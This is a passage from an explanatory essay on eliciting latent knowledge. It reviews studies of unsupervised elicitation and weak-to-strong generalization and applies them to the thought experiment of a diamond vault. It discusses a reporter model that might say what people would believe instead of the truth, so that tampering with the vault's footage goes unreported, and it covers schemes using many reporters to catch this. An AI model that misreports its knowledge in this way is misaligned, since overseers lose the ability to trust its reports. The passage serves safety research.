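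The method did no better than guessing when the experimenters defined good poems as those that mention the sun, because nothing in the model connected quality with the sun. So the method finds whatever concept the task makes most salient to the model, which was the right concept in the first task. In the vault, the most salient concept for a question about a diamond could just as easily be what people would say about it.

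Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested this weakness. They gave Llama 3.1 8B pairs of solutions to school mathematics problems, one right and one wrong, and added a distraction to one of the two at random. The distraction was either a character in the prompt agreeing with that solution, extra punctuation, or an unusual tense. Accuracy fell most for the most prominent distractions, and the character's agreement was the most prominent. They tested unsupervised methods and a probe trained on easy labelled statements about which of two numbers is larger. On a set of political claims, most methods sorted the claims by political leaning even when the prompt asked about factual correctness.

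Canavan and colleagues also tried training sets in which nearly all the examples were of one kind, such as computer commands that were 99% or 100% safe. Training data from a vault would be similarly lopsided if thefts were rare. In a third test, they mixed mathematics with political opinions that have no correct answer, to see whether the methods would assign less confidence to the opinions. No method was reliable on any of the three tests, though combining easy labels with unsupervised training helped in some cases.

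The opposite question is how many of a supervisor's errors a student will copy. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) describes the 2023 finding that started this research: a GPT-4-level model trained only on labels from a GPT-2-level model recovered a substantial part of the gap between them. It lists three explanations from later theory. The student may be able to represent more than the teacher, it may have had stronger regularization, or training may have stopped before it learned the teacher's mistakes. Harris and colleagues add that students in the 2023 work recovered more of the truth if they first had some unlabelled training related to the task, presumably because this made the right concept more prominent.

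These explanations don't help much if the supervisor's errors are simple and the student can represent them. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) studies supervisors with systematic biases and proposes retraining the student on the examples it is most confident about. That could remove scattered mistakes, but a reporter that has learned H is most confident when the footage is most convincing.

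It may also be impossible to tell from unlabelled scenes whether the student has improved on its supervisor. *Accuracy Is Not Value* proves this for a simple class of learners with an example of two possible worlds. The supervisors, inputs and trained students are identical in both, so only correct labels can show which world one is in. The student drops a component of the first supervisor's answers that it can't represent. In one world that component is part of the truth, and the student's average squared error is 1 higher than the supervisor's. In the other it is part of the supervisor's error, and the student's average squared error is 3 lower.

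The same need for correct labels limits every experiment in this area. We can interpret the 80% score because a record of the right answers existed, although the annotators didn't have it. Without that record, we couldn't tell whether a model that often disagreed with people was better informed than they were or simply wrong. Experimenters can hide the truth from a probe, a student or an annotator, but they need it themselves to mark the results. They can't mark results this way for undetectable tampering, because nobody knows the truth in those cases.

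In practice, Christiano and colleagues would train many reporters with different penalties and data, and reject a plan if any one of them reported tampering. A reporter that did well in training but fails later probably does so by agreeing with what people would think, so a single report of tampering deserves more trust than the majority. This reasoning fails if training rewarded the reporters for raising alarms or for disagreeing. Requiring the reporters to agree, as some prize entrants suggested, would instead favour whichever kind of reporter was more common. Canavan and colleagues found that combining several predictors made up for only part of the loss in their tests. In the vault, one direct translator among the reporters would be enough, but if every penalty happens to favour the simulator, none of them will report that the diamond is gone.
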